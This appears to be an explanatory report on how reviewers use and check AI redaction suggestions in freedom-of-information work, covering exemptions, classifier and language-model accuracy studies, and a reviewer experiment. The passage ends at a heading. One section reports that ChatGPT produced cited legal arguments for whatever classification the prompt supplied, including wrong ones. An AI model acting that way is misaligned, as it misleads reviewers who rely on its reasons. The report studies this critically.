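# How Reviewers Use and Check AI Suggestions in Freedom-of-Information Document Review

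## How freedom-of-information review works and where AI suggestions enter it

Freedom-of-information laws give the public a right to obtain records held by government bodies. Over 70 countries have such a law, according to *Decision support for detecting sensitive text in government records* (Branting, Brown and colleagues, 2023). The US Freedom of Information Act dates from 1966 and applies to the executive branch of the federal government. The UK act of the same name dates from 2000 and applies to public authorities more broadly. Both contain exemptions, which are legal grounds for withholding information, such as personal privacy or internal deliberation. Before an agency releases a record, somebody has to read it and redact, or remove, the exempt text. British officials usually call the reading sensitivity review, a term they also use for records being transferred to a public archive.

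*The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions* (Foster, 2026) reports that US agencies spent $723.4 million and employed 5,628 people to answer nearly 1.5 million requests in a single year. The backlog had passed 200,000 requests by fiscal 2022, according to *Freedom of Information Act* (2024), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. This workload explains the interest in software that makes suggestions, meaning proposals that a passage or document is or is not exempt, made before a person has decided. Agencies say that a person approves every suggestion, but how much protection that gives depends on what the person does before approving.

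### One request, from search to appeal

When a journalist asks a US agency for its emails about closing a regional office, staff log the request, check that it describes the records well enough to look for them, and start searching. The Freedom of Information Act (5 U.S.C. § 552) defines a search as reviewing records "manually or by automated means" to locate those that are responsive, meaning that they answer the request. The law therefore allows agencies to use software at this step. This definition covers only locating records, and staff decide later which parts are exempt.

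*A Reference Model for The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Bloom and Wilczek, 2023), which the research organisation MITRE produced with help from a working group of agency staff, gives the fullest public description of who does what. One person identifies the responsive records and may make a preliminary assessment of exemptions. A reviewer then determines what the agency can release, consulting other agencies where a record contains their information. Other staff prepare the release package, and a quality-control checker looks it over before it goes to the requester. *Information Management* (2005), an earlier account of federal practice, also includes a separate phase for approving the release.

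This second-level review can catch slips, but it is not an independent check, which would require a judgment made without seeing the tool's suggestion or the first reviewer's decision. When a second person signs off, the package they receive already contains the first reviewer's redactions. Bloom and Wilczek also expect that one person may hold several of the roles, as will often happen in a small office, in which case there may be no second reviewer.

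The agency has 20 working days to tell the requester what it will release and what it will withhold, with up to 10 more in unusual circumstances. If it withholds anything, the notice must give the names and positions of the people responsible, so a named official answers for each withholding even if software proposed it. The requester then has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, and after that can sue. In court, the agency must justify what it withheld to a judge, who decides the matter afresh and may read the unredacted record in private. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester may skip the internal appeal and go straight to court, as GAO explains.

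The British process is broadly similar. An authority has 20 working days to answer. A dissatisfied requester can ask it for an internal review, complain to an independent regulator and then appeal to a tribunal.

### What the reviewer is looking for

The US Act has nine exemptions. Barczewski (2024) stresses in *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, an overview for Congress, that these exemptions permit agencies to withhold information but do not require them to. An agency may use one only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release.

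Exemption 5 causes reviewers the most trouble. It covers memos and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not ordinarily obtain. Under it, agencies most often invoke the deliberative process privilege. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the privilege is meant to protect the quality of government decisions, because officials will not speak frankly to their superiors if every remark may become public. It also addresses the concern that the public may mistake a discarded proposal, or a reason nobody acted on, for the agency's actual policy or reasoning. Courts require the text to be both "predecisional", meaning it came before the agency adopted a policy, and "deliberative", meaning it was part of the agency's reasoning, such as a recommendation or an opinion on a legal or policy matter.

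The agency does not have to identify a specific decision that resulted, and text does not lose its protection just because a decision followed. The privilege ordinarily does not cover a document that explains a decision already made. It also does not cover any record that was at least 25 years old when the agency received the request.

Take an invented email in which a regional official writes to her director: "I think we should close the Dunmore office this year." If the director has not yet decided, and release would do foreseeable harm, the sentence is exempt. If she sends the same sentence to the landlord's agent, it is not, because the exemption covers only communications inside the government. (Some courts make an exception for outside consultants whose advice an agency has sought. A landlord with its own stake in the lease would hardly qualify.)

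The wording alone does not settle whether a passage is exempt. Branting and colleagues met this problem when they labelled White House files from the Clinton years to train a classifier. One paragraph factually described a mathematics and science quiz that parents would be able to download, but the original annotators had marked it exempt because it stood in a list beneath the words "The president could:". Another paragraph was full of opinion and recommendation but was not exempt, because it came in a letter from an outside advocacy group. Branting and colleagues therefore labelled a sentence as deliberative only if it was in an internal document and was deliberative when read in isolation. This made the classification task manageable but left the harder contextual judgments to the person using the tool.

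Exemptions 6 and 7(C) protect privacy. Exemption 6 applies to personnel, medical and similar files where release would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy", and the reviewer must weigh the individual's privacy against the public's interest in disclosure. Exemption 7(C) applies to law enforcement records and sets a lower bar for withholding. It omits the word "clearly" and requires only that release "could reasonably be expected" to be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. An official's name may therefore be releasable in meeting minutes but exempt in an investigation file. Agencies invoke these two exemptions more often than any others, but the practitioners Branting and colleagues consulted find that Exemption 5 usually takes far more time and expertise.

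Two sections of the UK Act matter for comparison, partly because British researchers have trained document classifiers on them. Section 27 covers information whose release would be likely to prejudice the UK's relations with other states or its interests abroad, and confidential information supplied by another state or an international organisation. The authority must still release this information unless the public interest in withholding it is stronger. Section 40 covers personal information. If the information is about someone other than the requester, whether it can be withheld depends mainly on whether release would breach data protection law. The Act's provisions for policy formulation and ministerial communications serve roughly the same purpose as the deliberative process privilege.

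When a US agency finds exempt text in a record, the Act requires it to delete that text and release "any reasonably segregable portion" of the rest. The agency must also mark, where technically feasible, how much it removed at each place and under which exemption. The Department of Justice has reminded agencies that they must consider individual portions of records. If the next line of the Dunmore email reads "The lease runs out in March", the reviewer should normally leave it in, since factual material is presumptively outside the privilege. Blacking out both lines would be over-redaction, which means withholding text that the law requires the agency to release. The opposite error is a missed exemption, where exempt text is released because neither the tool nor the reviewer caught it.

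### Where a tool comes in

The least intrusive tools rank documents, putting those most likely to be responsive, or most likely to be sensitive, first. Reviewers still decide about each document they open, but if the office stops reading halfway down the list, the ranking in effect determines how the unread documents are handled.

Other tools label a whole document as sensitive or not. These labels are useful for sorting work, such as sending likely Section 27 material to someone who knows the country concerned. They cannot satisfy the segregability rule by themselves, because the reviewer still has to find the sensitive sentences.

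A tool can also highlight passages. Branting and colleagues built the FOIA Assistant, which marks text that is likely to be exempt and lets an analyst accept or reject each mark. Leaving text unmarked implicitly suggests that the agency can release it.

The newest kind of tool drafts the redactions and gives a legal ground for each. A privacy assessment by the US health department (HHS, 2026) describes one such system. Large language models use the document's context and departmental guidance to propose which parts of a record to redact and under which exemption. Reviewers then edit and finalise the proposals before the system applies them. HHS listed the system as in testing in mid-2026. With a tool like this, the reviewer starts from a complete draft, and the work shifts from finding exempt text to checking whether the system has found it.

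### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

With any tool, a suggestion can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can follow it or override it by deciding differently. An override can also be right or wrong. Here are the possibilities for the Dunmore sentence in its original setting, an internal email from before the decision, where it is exempt.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
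| **Tool right** (flags the sentence) | The agency withholds it, correctly | The agency releases exempt text: under-reliance |
| **Tool wrong** (leaves it unmarked) | The agency releases exempt text: over-reliance, and a missed exemption | The reviewer spots it and redacts it, correctly |

If the same sentence were sent to the landlord's agent instead, a tool that worked from the sentence alone might still flag it. A reviewer who followed the flag would again be over-relying on the tool, this time causing over-redaction. The reviewer's job is to notice the address line and override the flag.

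Over-reliance means following a wrong suggestion, and under-reliance means overriding a right one. Psychologists call over-reliance automation bias when it is a general tendency rather than an isolated lapse. It is much older than language models and is well documented in aviation research. The EU's AI Act names it and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this will be easy to enforce. Proving that a reviewer was biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody can say with confidence. This difficulty varies between redactions. Few people would dispute that a private citizen's Social Security number should be redacted, but two experienced reviewers could well disagree about whether a paragraph is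 deliberative or whether releasing it would do any harm.

### Why agreement proves so little

If 100 of 1,000 passages are exempt and a tool flags 120 passages, 80 of them correctly, its recall (the share of exempt passages that it finds, also called the true positive rate) is 80%. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that are exempt) is 67%.

Plain accuracy would be a poor guide, since a tool that flagged nothing would judge 900 passages in 1,000 correctly. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of exempt and non-exempt passages judged correctly. For the imaginary tool, these shares are 80% and about 96%, so its balanced accuracy is 0.88. The tool that flags nothing scores 0.5, the same as chance.

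Of the tool's 60 errors, the 40 wrong flags are easier for a reviewer to find than the 20 missed passages. The wrong flags are all among the 120 highlighted passages, so anyone checking highlights will come across them. The missed passages are scattered through the 880 unmarked ones, about one in every 44, and a reviewer can find them only by reading text that the tool has in effect classified as safe.

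Suppose the agency then reports that its reviewers agreed with the tool 94% of the time. Either a perfect reviewer or one who overrode 60 suggestions at random would produce that figure. The perfect reviewer would override the 60 wrong suggestions and follow the other 940. The random reviewer would, on average, fix about four of the tool's errors and replace about 56 correct suggestions with wrong decisions, leaving roughly 113 mistakes where the tool alone made 60. A third reviewer who accepted every suggestion unread would agree with the tool 100% of the time and leave all 60 errors. Real reviewers do not override at random, but one with a firm and mistaken idea of Exemption 5 might do nearly as badly.

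High agreement can result from a good tool and a careful reviewer, or from a reviewer who has stopped checking the suggestions, whatever the tool's quality. To distinguish the two, someone has to establish the right answers separately and measure how often people follow the tool when it is wrong. A rate that counts only accepted highlights is even less informative because it excludes the 20 missed passages.

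Usability measures can mislead in much the same way. ISO 9241-11 defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. For redaction, effectiveness means accurate and complete decisions, efficiency concerns the time and effort they take, and satisfaction is how reviewers feel about using the tool. Evaluators can measure efficiency with a stopwatch and satisfaction with a questionnaire, but to measure effectiveness they need documents whose correct redactions are already known. A reviewer who stops reading unmarked text will finish more pages an hour and may find the work less tiring, so the tool will seem fast and pleasant to use even as more exempt passages are released. Software that reliably handles phone numbers could also speed up review while leaving people more time for difficult deliberative passages,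 and evaluators could not tell the two cases apart from timesheets alone.

### The error that nobody reports

Agencies get some feedback from outside, but more about missed redactions than about wrongful ones. When an agency fails to redact a name, the person concerned may discover it, or the requester may point it out or publish it. A name deep in a release of several thousand pages could go unread for years, but it is visible to anyone who reaches that page. When an agency wrongly redacts a sentence, the requester sees only a black box with an exemption number and cannot check whether the exemption applies to the hidden text.

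Foster argues that agencies routinely give boilerplate reasons for redactions and comply fully only when someone sues. In one of his examples, a law firm asked the Department of Veterans Affairs for records on how veterans come to be listed in a firearms background-check system. The department did not adequately explain its redactions, so the firm sued, and an appeals court agreed that the department had fallen well short of its obligation.

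Most requesters never sue. Requesters filed 889 federal lawsuits in 2024, about one for every 1,700 requests received that fiscal year, and some of those lawsuits were about delay rather than redaction. Internal appeals cost less and presumably catch more errors, but they also depend on a requester suspecting a mistake in a passage he or she cannot read.

An agency that relies on complaints will therefore learn much more about its leaks than about its over-redactions, very few of which draw complaints. The obvious response to a leak is to set the tool to flag more text and to tell reviewers to be more careful about removing flags. That may well prevent the next leak, but it will also hide more text that the public was entitled to read.

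## How accurate the suggestions are and what errors they leave to the reviewer

Researchers who want to test software on deliberative text cannot read what agencies have withheld. For *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021) instead used Clinton White House files kept by Elena Kagan, then a White House lawyer, and her colleague Cynthia Rice. A president can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years, after which Exemption 5 no longer protects it. Baron, a specialist in freedom-of-information law, labelled each paragraph as exempt or not. The main published tests on deliberative text have used this corpus since.

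The labelling was simpler than a real review. Baron treated every document as a draft, in most batches skipped documents that looked unlikely to contain privileged text, and did not ask whether release would cause foreseeable harm. An agency would therefore have to release some of the text labelled exempt in the corpus.

### Early classifiers and the problem of a new custodian

Baron and the two computer scientists trained standard statistical classifiers to label paragraphs based on their words, using some of the existing labels for training and others for testing. They scored the results with F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which combines precision (P) and recall (R). When the training and test paragraphs came from the same official's files and the same lawyer had labeled them, the best classifiers scored between 70% and 83%.

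Scores fell sharply when classifiers were trained on one person's files and tested on another's. A classifier trained on Kagan's files reached 57% at best on Rice's, compared with 39% for flagging every paragraph. One trained on Rice's files reached 54% on Kagan's, compared with 49% for flagging every paragraph. That small lead disappeared once Baron and colleagues removed headers and signature blocks, which are easy to get right. Flagging everything then scored 55% and the best classifier 53%.

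The words the classifiers relied on suggest why. In one run, "vouchers" and "accreditation" counted strongly towards a paragraph being exempt, and "radiation" and "police" counted against. These words seem to reflect what Kagan was working on, and would be little use on another official's email. (Keywords that Baron chose in advance did even worse, finding only about a third of the exempt paragraphs.) Since an agency constantly deals with new custodians, the lower scores probably better predict how such a classifier would perform there.

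Branting and colleagues then relabelled the corpus by sentence and trained a classifier on top of BERT, an early language model that captures more about a passage than its word counts. They trained it on some batches of files and tested it on another, and also ran a test with all the batches mixed. Median balanced accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.80 across these tests, which is well above chance but far too low to use without a reviewer. *Improving Automated Detection of FOIA Deliberative Process Privilege Content* (Giannella, Branting and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gain from BERT on the original paragraph labels.

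A general-purpose chatbot did worse than a trained classifier. In 2023, Baron, Rollings and Oard, in *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege*, gave 1,719 paragraphs to ChatGPT-3.5, one at a time, and asked whether each would be protected. Many answers were hedged. If "possibly exempt" counted as a flag, the best F1 was 0.584, or 0.610 if "unsure" also counted as not exempt. The trained classifier scored 0.704 on the same collection, and flagging every paragraph would have scored 0.620. If only definite answers counted, recall never passed 27%.

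ChatGPT's explanations for its suggestions were another concern. One memo set out two options for compensating uranium miners with lung cancer, both awaiting a decision. ChatGPT classed Option A as a final decision, and so not exempt, and Option B as a recommendation, and so exempt. When the researchers stated in the prompt that both paragraphs were deliberative, ChatGPT produced an argument for that with case citations, and it did the same when they stated that both were factual. In the small sample where the researchers supplied a wrong answer, ChatGPT usually produced an argument for it. The model is now very old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead, but a fluent legal reason is not much evidence that a suggestion is right.

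### Current language models on the same sentences

*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested two newer models on the same Clinton sentences. Agencies often cannot send unreleased records to an outside company, so the main model was Qwen3.5 9B, an open model small enough to run on site on a single graphics card. The paper compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive commercial model from Google. Neither was the strongest model available, so other language models might score higher.

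The local model found fewer than half of the deliberative sentences when the prompt contained only the question. It did much better when the prompt set out the legal test in steps: whether the matter was still undecided, whether the sentence gave an opinion or recommendation, and then the conclusion. Larooij and Graus got the best result by adding five worked examples, taken from sentences the model had got wrong in other batches. Gemini did best with only the question, without the steps or examples.

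They ranked the results by recall and by F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight: F2 = 5PR / (4P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. In the table below, the error counts and the entire last row are calculated from the published rates, using 4,502 sentences, of which 1,291 are deliberative.

| System | Recall | Precision | F2 | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
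| BERT (2023) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | about 370 | about 340 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, bare question | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.49 | about 700 | about 240 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, steps and examples | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.73 | about 260 | about 870 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bare question | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.74 | about 250 | about 840 |
| Flag every sentence | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0 | 3,211 |

The best local setup catches roughly 115 more deliberative sentences than BERT but adds about 530 wrong flags, or between four and five for each extra catch. Its balanced accuracy is about 0.76, within the range that BERT had already reached. On this mixed test, three years of progress in small models mostly changed the balance between missed sentences and wrong flags.

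That comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, because BERT had trained on sentences from the same files it was tested on, whereas the language models needed no training beyond a few examples. The earlier team also counted fewer non-deliberative sentences, so the precision figures are not strictly comparable. Batch K2 gives a fairer comparison, because BERT had to learn from the other batches. There, BERT found 57% of the deliberative sentences, the local model 75% and Gemini 83%, with precision roughly unchanged. This is a real improvement for an office that is always reviewing files from new people.

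The F2 scores need careful interpretation because flagging every sentence, which gives the reviewer no useful information, already scores 0.67. Larooij and Graus favour recall because, they argue, failing to redact sensitive text does more harm than suggesting too many redactions. That is reasonable as long as someone removes the surplus suggestions; otherwise, each of the 870 wrong flags becomes an over-redaction.

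Using the model to criticise its own answers did not reduce errors. Larooij and Graus also tried having one copy of the model propose an answer, a second criticise it and a third settle any dispute. They looked at 1,538 sentences where the third copy accepted the criticism and changed the first answer. The change removed a flag in 1,087 sentences, correctly in 611 and wrongly in 476. It added a flag in the other 451, correctly in only 129. Overall, these changes made slightly more answers worse (798) than better (740). A stronger model might well be a better critic, but an agency should test that before counting automated criticism as a check.

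Only 268 of the 1,291 deliberative sentences were classified correctly under all eight ways of prompting. Most of these are easy to recognize, since 85% contain a first-person word such as "I" or "we" and 75% contain a verb such as "could" or "should", compared with 35% and 17% of the non-deliberative sentences that were classified correctly under every prompt. The missed sentences presumably include many terse, impersonal recommendations, which a tired reviewer could also overlook.

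### Sentences that depend on their surroundings

The parents' quiz listed under "The president could:" and the advocacy group's opinionated letter are difficult for any tool that reads one sentence at a time, because the information needed to decide each case is outside the sentence.

Scores on the relabelled corpus largely leave out these cases. Branting and colleagues judged each sentence on its own, so they counted the quiz as non-deliberative. They also dropped the paragraphs labelled non-exempt in outsiders' documents. A tool that leaves the quiz unmarked is scored as correct, but a reviewer who relies on it releases exempt text. Nobody has measured, on these sentences, how often a tool flags outsiders' opinions. A recall of 0.80 on this corpus means that the tool found 80% of the sentences that look deliberative on their own. Its recall on everything the exemption covers could be a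 good deal lower.

The paragraph tests give some idea of how much accuracy is lost to false flags that a person would hardly ever make. Baron and colleagues had set aside 286 paragraphs from documents that any human reviewer would rule out at a glance, such as newspaper articles. When they put these back into both training and testing, the best F1 fell modestly, from 70% to 67%. When only the test included them, the best score of a classifier trained on the K2 batch fell by a similar amount, from 53% to 49%.

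In the ChatGPT test, adding a memo's header to the prompt as context raised F1 by eight to ten points, probably because the header often shows who wrote to whom. Larooij and Graus suggest giving newer models more of the document, but they did not test this, and the sentence labels would not be suitable for judging the result.

### A test from litigation

Lawyers in civil cases have long used similar tools for a related task, finding the documents that answer a demand from the other side or a regulator. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, tested a generative tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, on 1,600 documents from a closed regulatory matter. Two lawyers who had led the original review judged 559 documents responsive. The tool flagged 554, of which 469 were among the 559, so its recall was 83.9% and its precision 84.7%. The final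 article, published in 2026, gives these figures. A pre-publication excerpt, marked as subject to revision, gives recall as 89%, which doesn't match the published counts.

Of the 90 misses, 69 were among the 368 documents that the tool had classed as "borderline". Another 11 were in small groups of junk files and processing errors, and only 10 were among the 600 documents that the tool had rejected outright. A reviewer who read the borderline documents would have found most of the misses with much less work than searching all the unmarked material. A redaction tool that marked uncertain passages could offer reviewers the same advantage, provided that those passages contained a similar share of its misses.

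This is encouraging, but the test covered whether documents were responsive, not whether they were exempt, and labelling whole documents is easier than deciding which sentences to black out. The law firm that ran the test also uses such tools for its clients, and it had first refined the instructions on two sets of fifty documents. The tool read only the extracted text of one document at a time, and it made familiar errors when the information it needed was elsewhere. On an issue that concerned only the year 2023, it found all 17 relevant documents but wrongly flagged 76 others, apparently because it did not have access to the dates. In another group of files, the explanatory cover pages had become separate documents, and the extracted text did not show which boxes on a checklist were ticked.

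The same firm later tested the tool on 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. Measured against an expert's reading of a random sample of 1,000 documents, the tool's recall was 87.7% and its precision was only 28.6%.

That drop in precision can occur without the tool getting worse at telling documents apart, because when few documents are responsive, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. In the first test, 35% of the documents were responsive. With borderline documents counted as flagged, the tool wrongly flagged 37% of the non-responsive documents and had a precision of 58%. In the opioid test, it wrongly flagged about 17% of the non-responsive documents, but precision was half as high because only 7% of the documents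 were responsive.

The Clinton scores have the same weakness. About 29% of the sentences in the 2026 test are deliberative, but the researchers left out another batch in which the share was 8%. If the best local setup had the same hit and false-alarm rates on that batch, about one flag in five would be right instead of one in two. Many agency files probably resemble the omitted batch more than the tested ones, and reviewers of those files would spend most of their time clearing wrong flags.

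### When the experts disagree

All these scores were calculated by assuming that somebody's labels were correct. For the K2 batch, a second freedom-of-information attorney labelled the same 447 paragraphs independently of Baron, and the two disagreed on 75. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.67, a level usually called substantial.

In 69 of the 75 disagreements, the second lawyer thought the paragraph exempt and Baron did not. Scored against Baron's labels as a tool would be, the second lawyer would have a recall of 96%, a precision of 70% and an F1 of 81%. The best classifier on this batch, trained and tested on labels that the two lawyers had settled together, scored 83%. Above about that level, it is hard to know whether a higher score reflects better legal judgment or closer imitation of whoever did the labelling.

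After discussion, the lawyers agreed on every paragraph in K2 and counted 222 as exempt. Baron had marked 164 of these (74%) when working alone. The second lawyer had marked 218 of them, plus 11 that the two later agreed were not exempt. Baron alone labelled the other batches, and Branting and colleagues looked for deliberative sentences only in paragraphs already marked exempt. If Baron read the privilege as narrowly in those batches, another competent lawyer would accept some of the tools' flags that were counted as wrong. A narrow reading there may also partly explain why classifiers trained on the other batches had such low recall on K2.

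Many of the disputed paragraphs were talking points for an official about to announce a policy. Two 2018 decisions from the federal trial court in Washington conflict on whether the privilege covers such material. A tool cannot be accurate about a question the courts have not settled, but it could help by sending such passages to someone senior.

Litigation reviewers agree even less. In the opioid data, the first-level reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert judged responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents they had accepted. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents both people marked divided by the number at least one of them marked. The expert's overlap was 0.32 with the first-level reviewers and 0.42 with the tool's more confident flags. Earlier studies they cite found overlaps of 0.16 to 0.35 for pairs of professional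 reviewers, and 0.60 to 0.81 for one state archivist who judged the same records twice. The two lawyers on K2 had an overlap of 0.68, so they agreed with each other about as much as the archivist agreed with himself. The Clinton labels are therefore respectable by the standards of the field, but a difference of a few points between two tools tested on them means very little.

### How many errors remain after review

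With a tool's recall and precision, and some idea of how good the reviewer is, an agency can estimate what will get through. Let E be the number of exempt sentences, r the tool's recall and p its precision. The reviewer catches a share c of the sentences that the tool missed and rejects a share j of its wrong flags. Then:

- Missed exemptions left = E × (1 − r) × (1 − c)
- Over-redactions left = E × r × (1 − p) / p × (1 − j)

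In a hypothetical request with 10,000 sentences, of which 2,500 are exempt, a tool with recall of 0.85 and precision of 0.70 would correctly flag 2,125 sentences, miss 375 and wrongly flag about 911. This assumed performance is better than any of the sentence-level results above.

A reviewer who catches 30% of the misses and rejects half of the wrong flags leaves about 263 leaks and 455 over-redactions, while one who catches 80% of the misses and rejects 80% of the wrong flags leaves 75 leaks and 182 over-redactions. Both use the same tool, so the agency could not have used its accuracy score alone to predict which result it would get.

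Both formulas hold only if the reviewer never overrides a correct suggestion, either by clearing a correct flag or by redacting a sentence that the tool rightly left alone. Real reviewers will do some of each. If the reviewer wrongly clears a share s of the correct flags, the number of leaks rises by E × r × s. Because most flags are correct, even a small s adds many leaks.

| Invented reviewer | Misses caught | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags wrongly cleared | Leaks | Over-redactions |
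|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 375 | 911 |
| Hurried | 30% | 50% | 0% | 263 | 455 |
| Careful | 80% | 80% | 0% | 75 | 182 |
| Careful but overconfident | 80% | 80% | 10% | 288 | 182 |

The overconfident reviewer spots as many of the tool's errors as the careful reviewer but releases nearly four times as many exempt sentences. That is also more than the hurried reviewer releases.

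The opioid data suggest that 10% may be optimistic. Cormack and Grossman calculated that if the first-level reviewers had had the final say on the tool's flags, recall, as judged by the expert, would have fallen from about 88% to 59.5%. The reviewers would have thrown out roughly a third of the tool's correct finds. At that rate, the reviewer's decisions alone would add about 680 leaks to the invented request. Some of the documents the opioid reviewers would have thrown out were surely arguable, given how often they and the expert disagreed. They had also made their decisions without using this tool's labels. Reviewers who can see a flag may be less likely to remove it, which would preserve some wrong flags as well as right ones.

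## An experiment with reviewers judging government documents, with and without predictions

McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, computer scientists at the University of Glasgow, appear to have been the first to test how reviewers use suggestions about freedom-of-information exemptions, on documents that experts had already labelled. *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers in Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019) gives the main results, and *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020) gives a much fuller account. People who saw suggestions, which both papers call predictions, were faster and more accurate than those who did not. It is harder to tell whether they also noticed when a suggestion was wrong.

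### The task and the three batches

McDonald and colleagues recruited eight people with a background in politics or international relations. All knew the UK Freedom of Information Act, but none was an expert reviewer. They had an hour's training, practised on eight documents and then judged 60 real internal government documents, typically about 500 words long. They decided whether each document contained information covered by Section 27 (international relations) or Section 40 (personal information). The work took each person at least ten hours over several sessions.

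The documents came in three batches of 20, each containing five sensitive documents. Participants saw no suggestions in one batch. In another, they saw suggestions from a simulated classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.7, about what real classifiers for these exemptions achieved at the time. It flagged three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three of the other 15. In the remaining batch, every suggestion was right. Participants knew that the classifier could make mistakes, but not how many it made.

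"Right" here means matching an expert's label. The 60 test documents came from a collection of 4,000 that 24 reviewers from UK government departments had labelled before the experiment. The reviewers worked without suggestions, and each document was labelled by one reviewer.

Each suggestion appeared above the document with a confidence score, so participants saw it before reading. They had to write a short comment on every decision. If they marked a document sensitive, they also had to highlight all the sensitive text, which made it hard to accept a "sensitive" suggestion without finding text to justify it. Accepting a "not sensitive" suggestion required only the comment. The researchers advised participants to read each document in full but could not make them do so.

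### What changed when people saw suggestions

Mean balanced accuracy was 0.50 without suggestions, 0.69 with the imperfect classifier and 0.80 with the perfect one. The error counts below are calculated from each participant's rates in the 2020 paper.

| | No suggestions | Imperfect classifier | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents missed (of 40 judgments) | 27 | 17 | 6 |
| Other documents marked sensitive (of 120 judgments) | 38 | 24 | 27 |
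| Average errors per participant (of 20) | 8.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Classifier's own errors (of 20) | – | 5 | 0 |
| Published mean speed (words a minute) | 151 | 260 | 244 |

Without predictions, participants averaged eight errors across the 20 documents, more than the five they would have made by marking every document "not sensitive" without opening it.

Reviewers did much better with suggestions, but on average no better than either classifier. They made about as many errors as the imperfect classifier and four more than the perfect one. Only two of the eight beat the imperfect classifier's balanced accuracy. In this experiment, accepting every suggestion unread would have led to slightly fewer errors than having these reviewers check them, though experienced reviewers might well add more.

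The participants' rates show that they found 34 of the 40 sensitive documents with the perfect classifier, up from 23 with the imperfect one, but cleared slightly fewer of the non-sensitive documents (93 of 120, down from 96). Both papers instead attribute the improvement mainly to people clearing more of the non-sensitive documents. This mistake seems to come from the F2 scores, which the papers describe as hardly differing between the two batches. Recalculated from the participants' rates, mean F2 rises from about 0.55 to 0.77. The same rates exactly reproduce the 2019 paper's test statistic for balanced accuracy, so the rates are probably right and the F2 scores wrong.

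The improvement over no suggestions was statistically significant for both classifiers. The difference between the two classifiers is less certain. It was significant in 2019 (p = 0.04) but not in the main pairwise test of 2020, which used a stricter threshold because it made several comparisons.

The published speed gain of 72% with the imperfect classifier is hard to accept, because the 2020 paper's breakdown of speeds by decision shows no change nearly as large. Reviewers were 38% faster at marking a document sensitive when they agreed with a flag, and 28% faster at clearing one when they agreed that it was not sensitive. When they disagreed, they were slower on average. Weighting the paper's mean speeds for the two kinds of judgment by how often reviewers made each gives roughly 180 words a minute without suggestions and 237 with them, a gain of about 31%.

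The measure itself may be part of the problem. To allow for slow and fast readers, the researchers calculated speed as

words / exp(log t + μ − μ<sub>α</sub>)

where t is the time spent on the document, μ is the average log time over all participants and documents, and μ<sub>α</sub> is the participant's own average. The paper describes μ<sub>α</sub> as an average within one condition. Taken literally, this adjustment would give every participant the same average log time with and without suggestions, and so remove the very difference that the researchers wanted to measure. Perhaps they calculated it differently from how they described it. Document length matters too, since the unaided batch averaged 427 words a document and the other two about 515. Writing a comment takes up a smaller share of the time on a longer document, which raises the number of words a minute.

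### Following the classifier or ignoring it

With the imperfect classifier, participants found 57.5% of the sensitive documents and cleared 80% of the others, close to the classifier's own rates of 60% and 80%. The obvious explanation is that participants followed its suggestions.

However, a reviewer who ignored the suggestions, but whose own judgment happened to be right on 57.5% of sensitive documents and 80% of the rest, would have got the same scores as one who followed every suggestion.

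| In a batch of 20 | Follows every suggestion | Ignores every suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's five errors corrected | 0 | about 3.6 |
| Right suggestions overridden | 0 | about 3.7 |
| Errors remaining | 5 | about 5.1 |
| Agreement with the classifier | 100% | about 64% |

Balanced accuracy does not distinguish between these two reviewers, but one would be much more useful to an agency than the other. The follower contributes nothing. The other reviewer disagrees with the classifier on about seven documents, and if a senior colleague decided those seven correctly, only one or two errors would remain in the batch.

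They could be distinguished by how people handled the five wrong suggestions, but the 2020 paper does not report this separately. Its analysis of agreement by confidence level combines the imperfect and perfect batches. Its analysis of reviewing times treats a suggestion as correct whenever the participant agreed with it.

Together, the eight participants made 160 judgments with the imperfect classifier, and their individual scores show that they overrode at least 15 of its suggestions and at most 81. One participant's totals matched the classifier's exactly, but that participant could have followed every suggestion or overridden as many as ten.

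The results from the perfect batch can help us guess where in this range the truth lies. Every suggestion in that batch was right, and participants accepted 85% of the flags and 77.5% of the "not sensitive" suggestions. If they had accepted right suggestions at the same rates in the imperfect batch, their totals would imply that they caught only 16% of the sensitive documents the classifier missed and rejected 90% of its wrong flags. This is plausible, since wrong flags are easier to find than misses. These rates would give c = 0.16 and j = 0.9 in the formulas for errors remaining after review.

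This guess depends heavily on the assumed acceptance rate, though. If participants had accepted 90% of the right "not sensitive" suggestions in the imperfect batch, the estimated share of wrong flags rejected would drop from 90% to 40%. The two batches contained different documents, so there is no strong reason to expect the same acceptance rates in both.

### Overriding the perfect classifier

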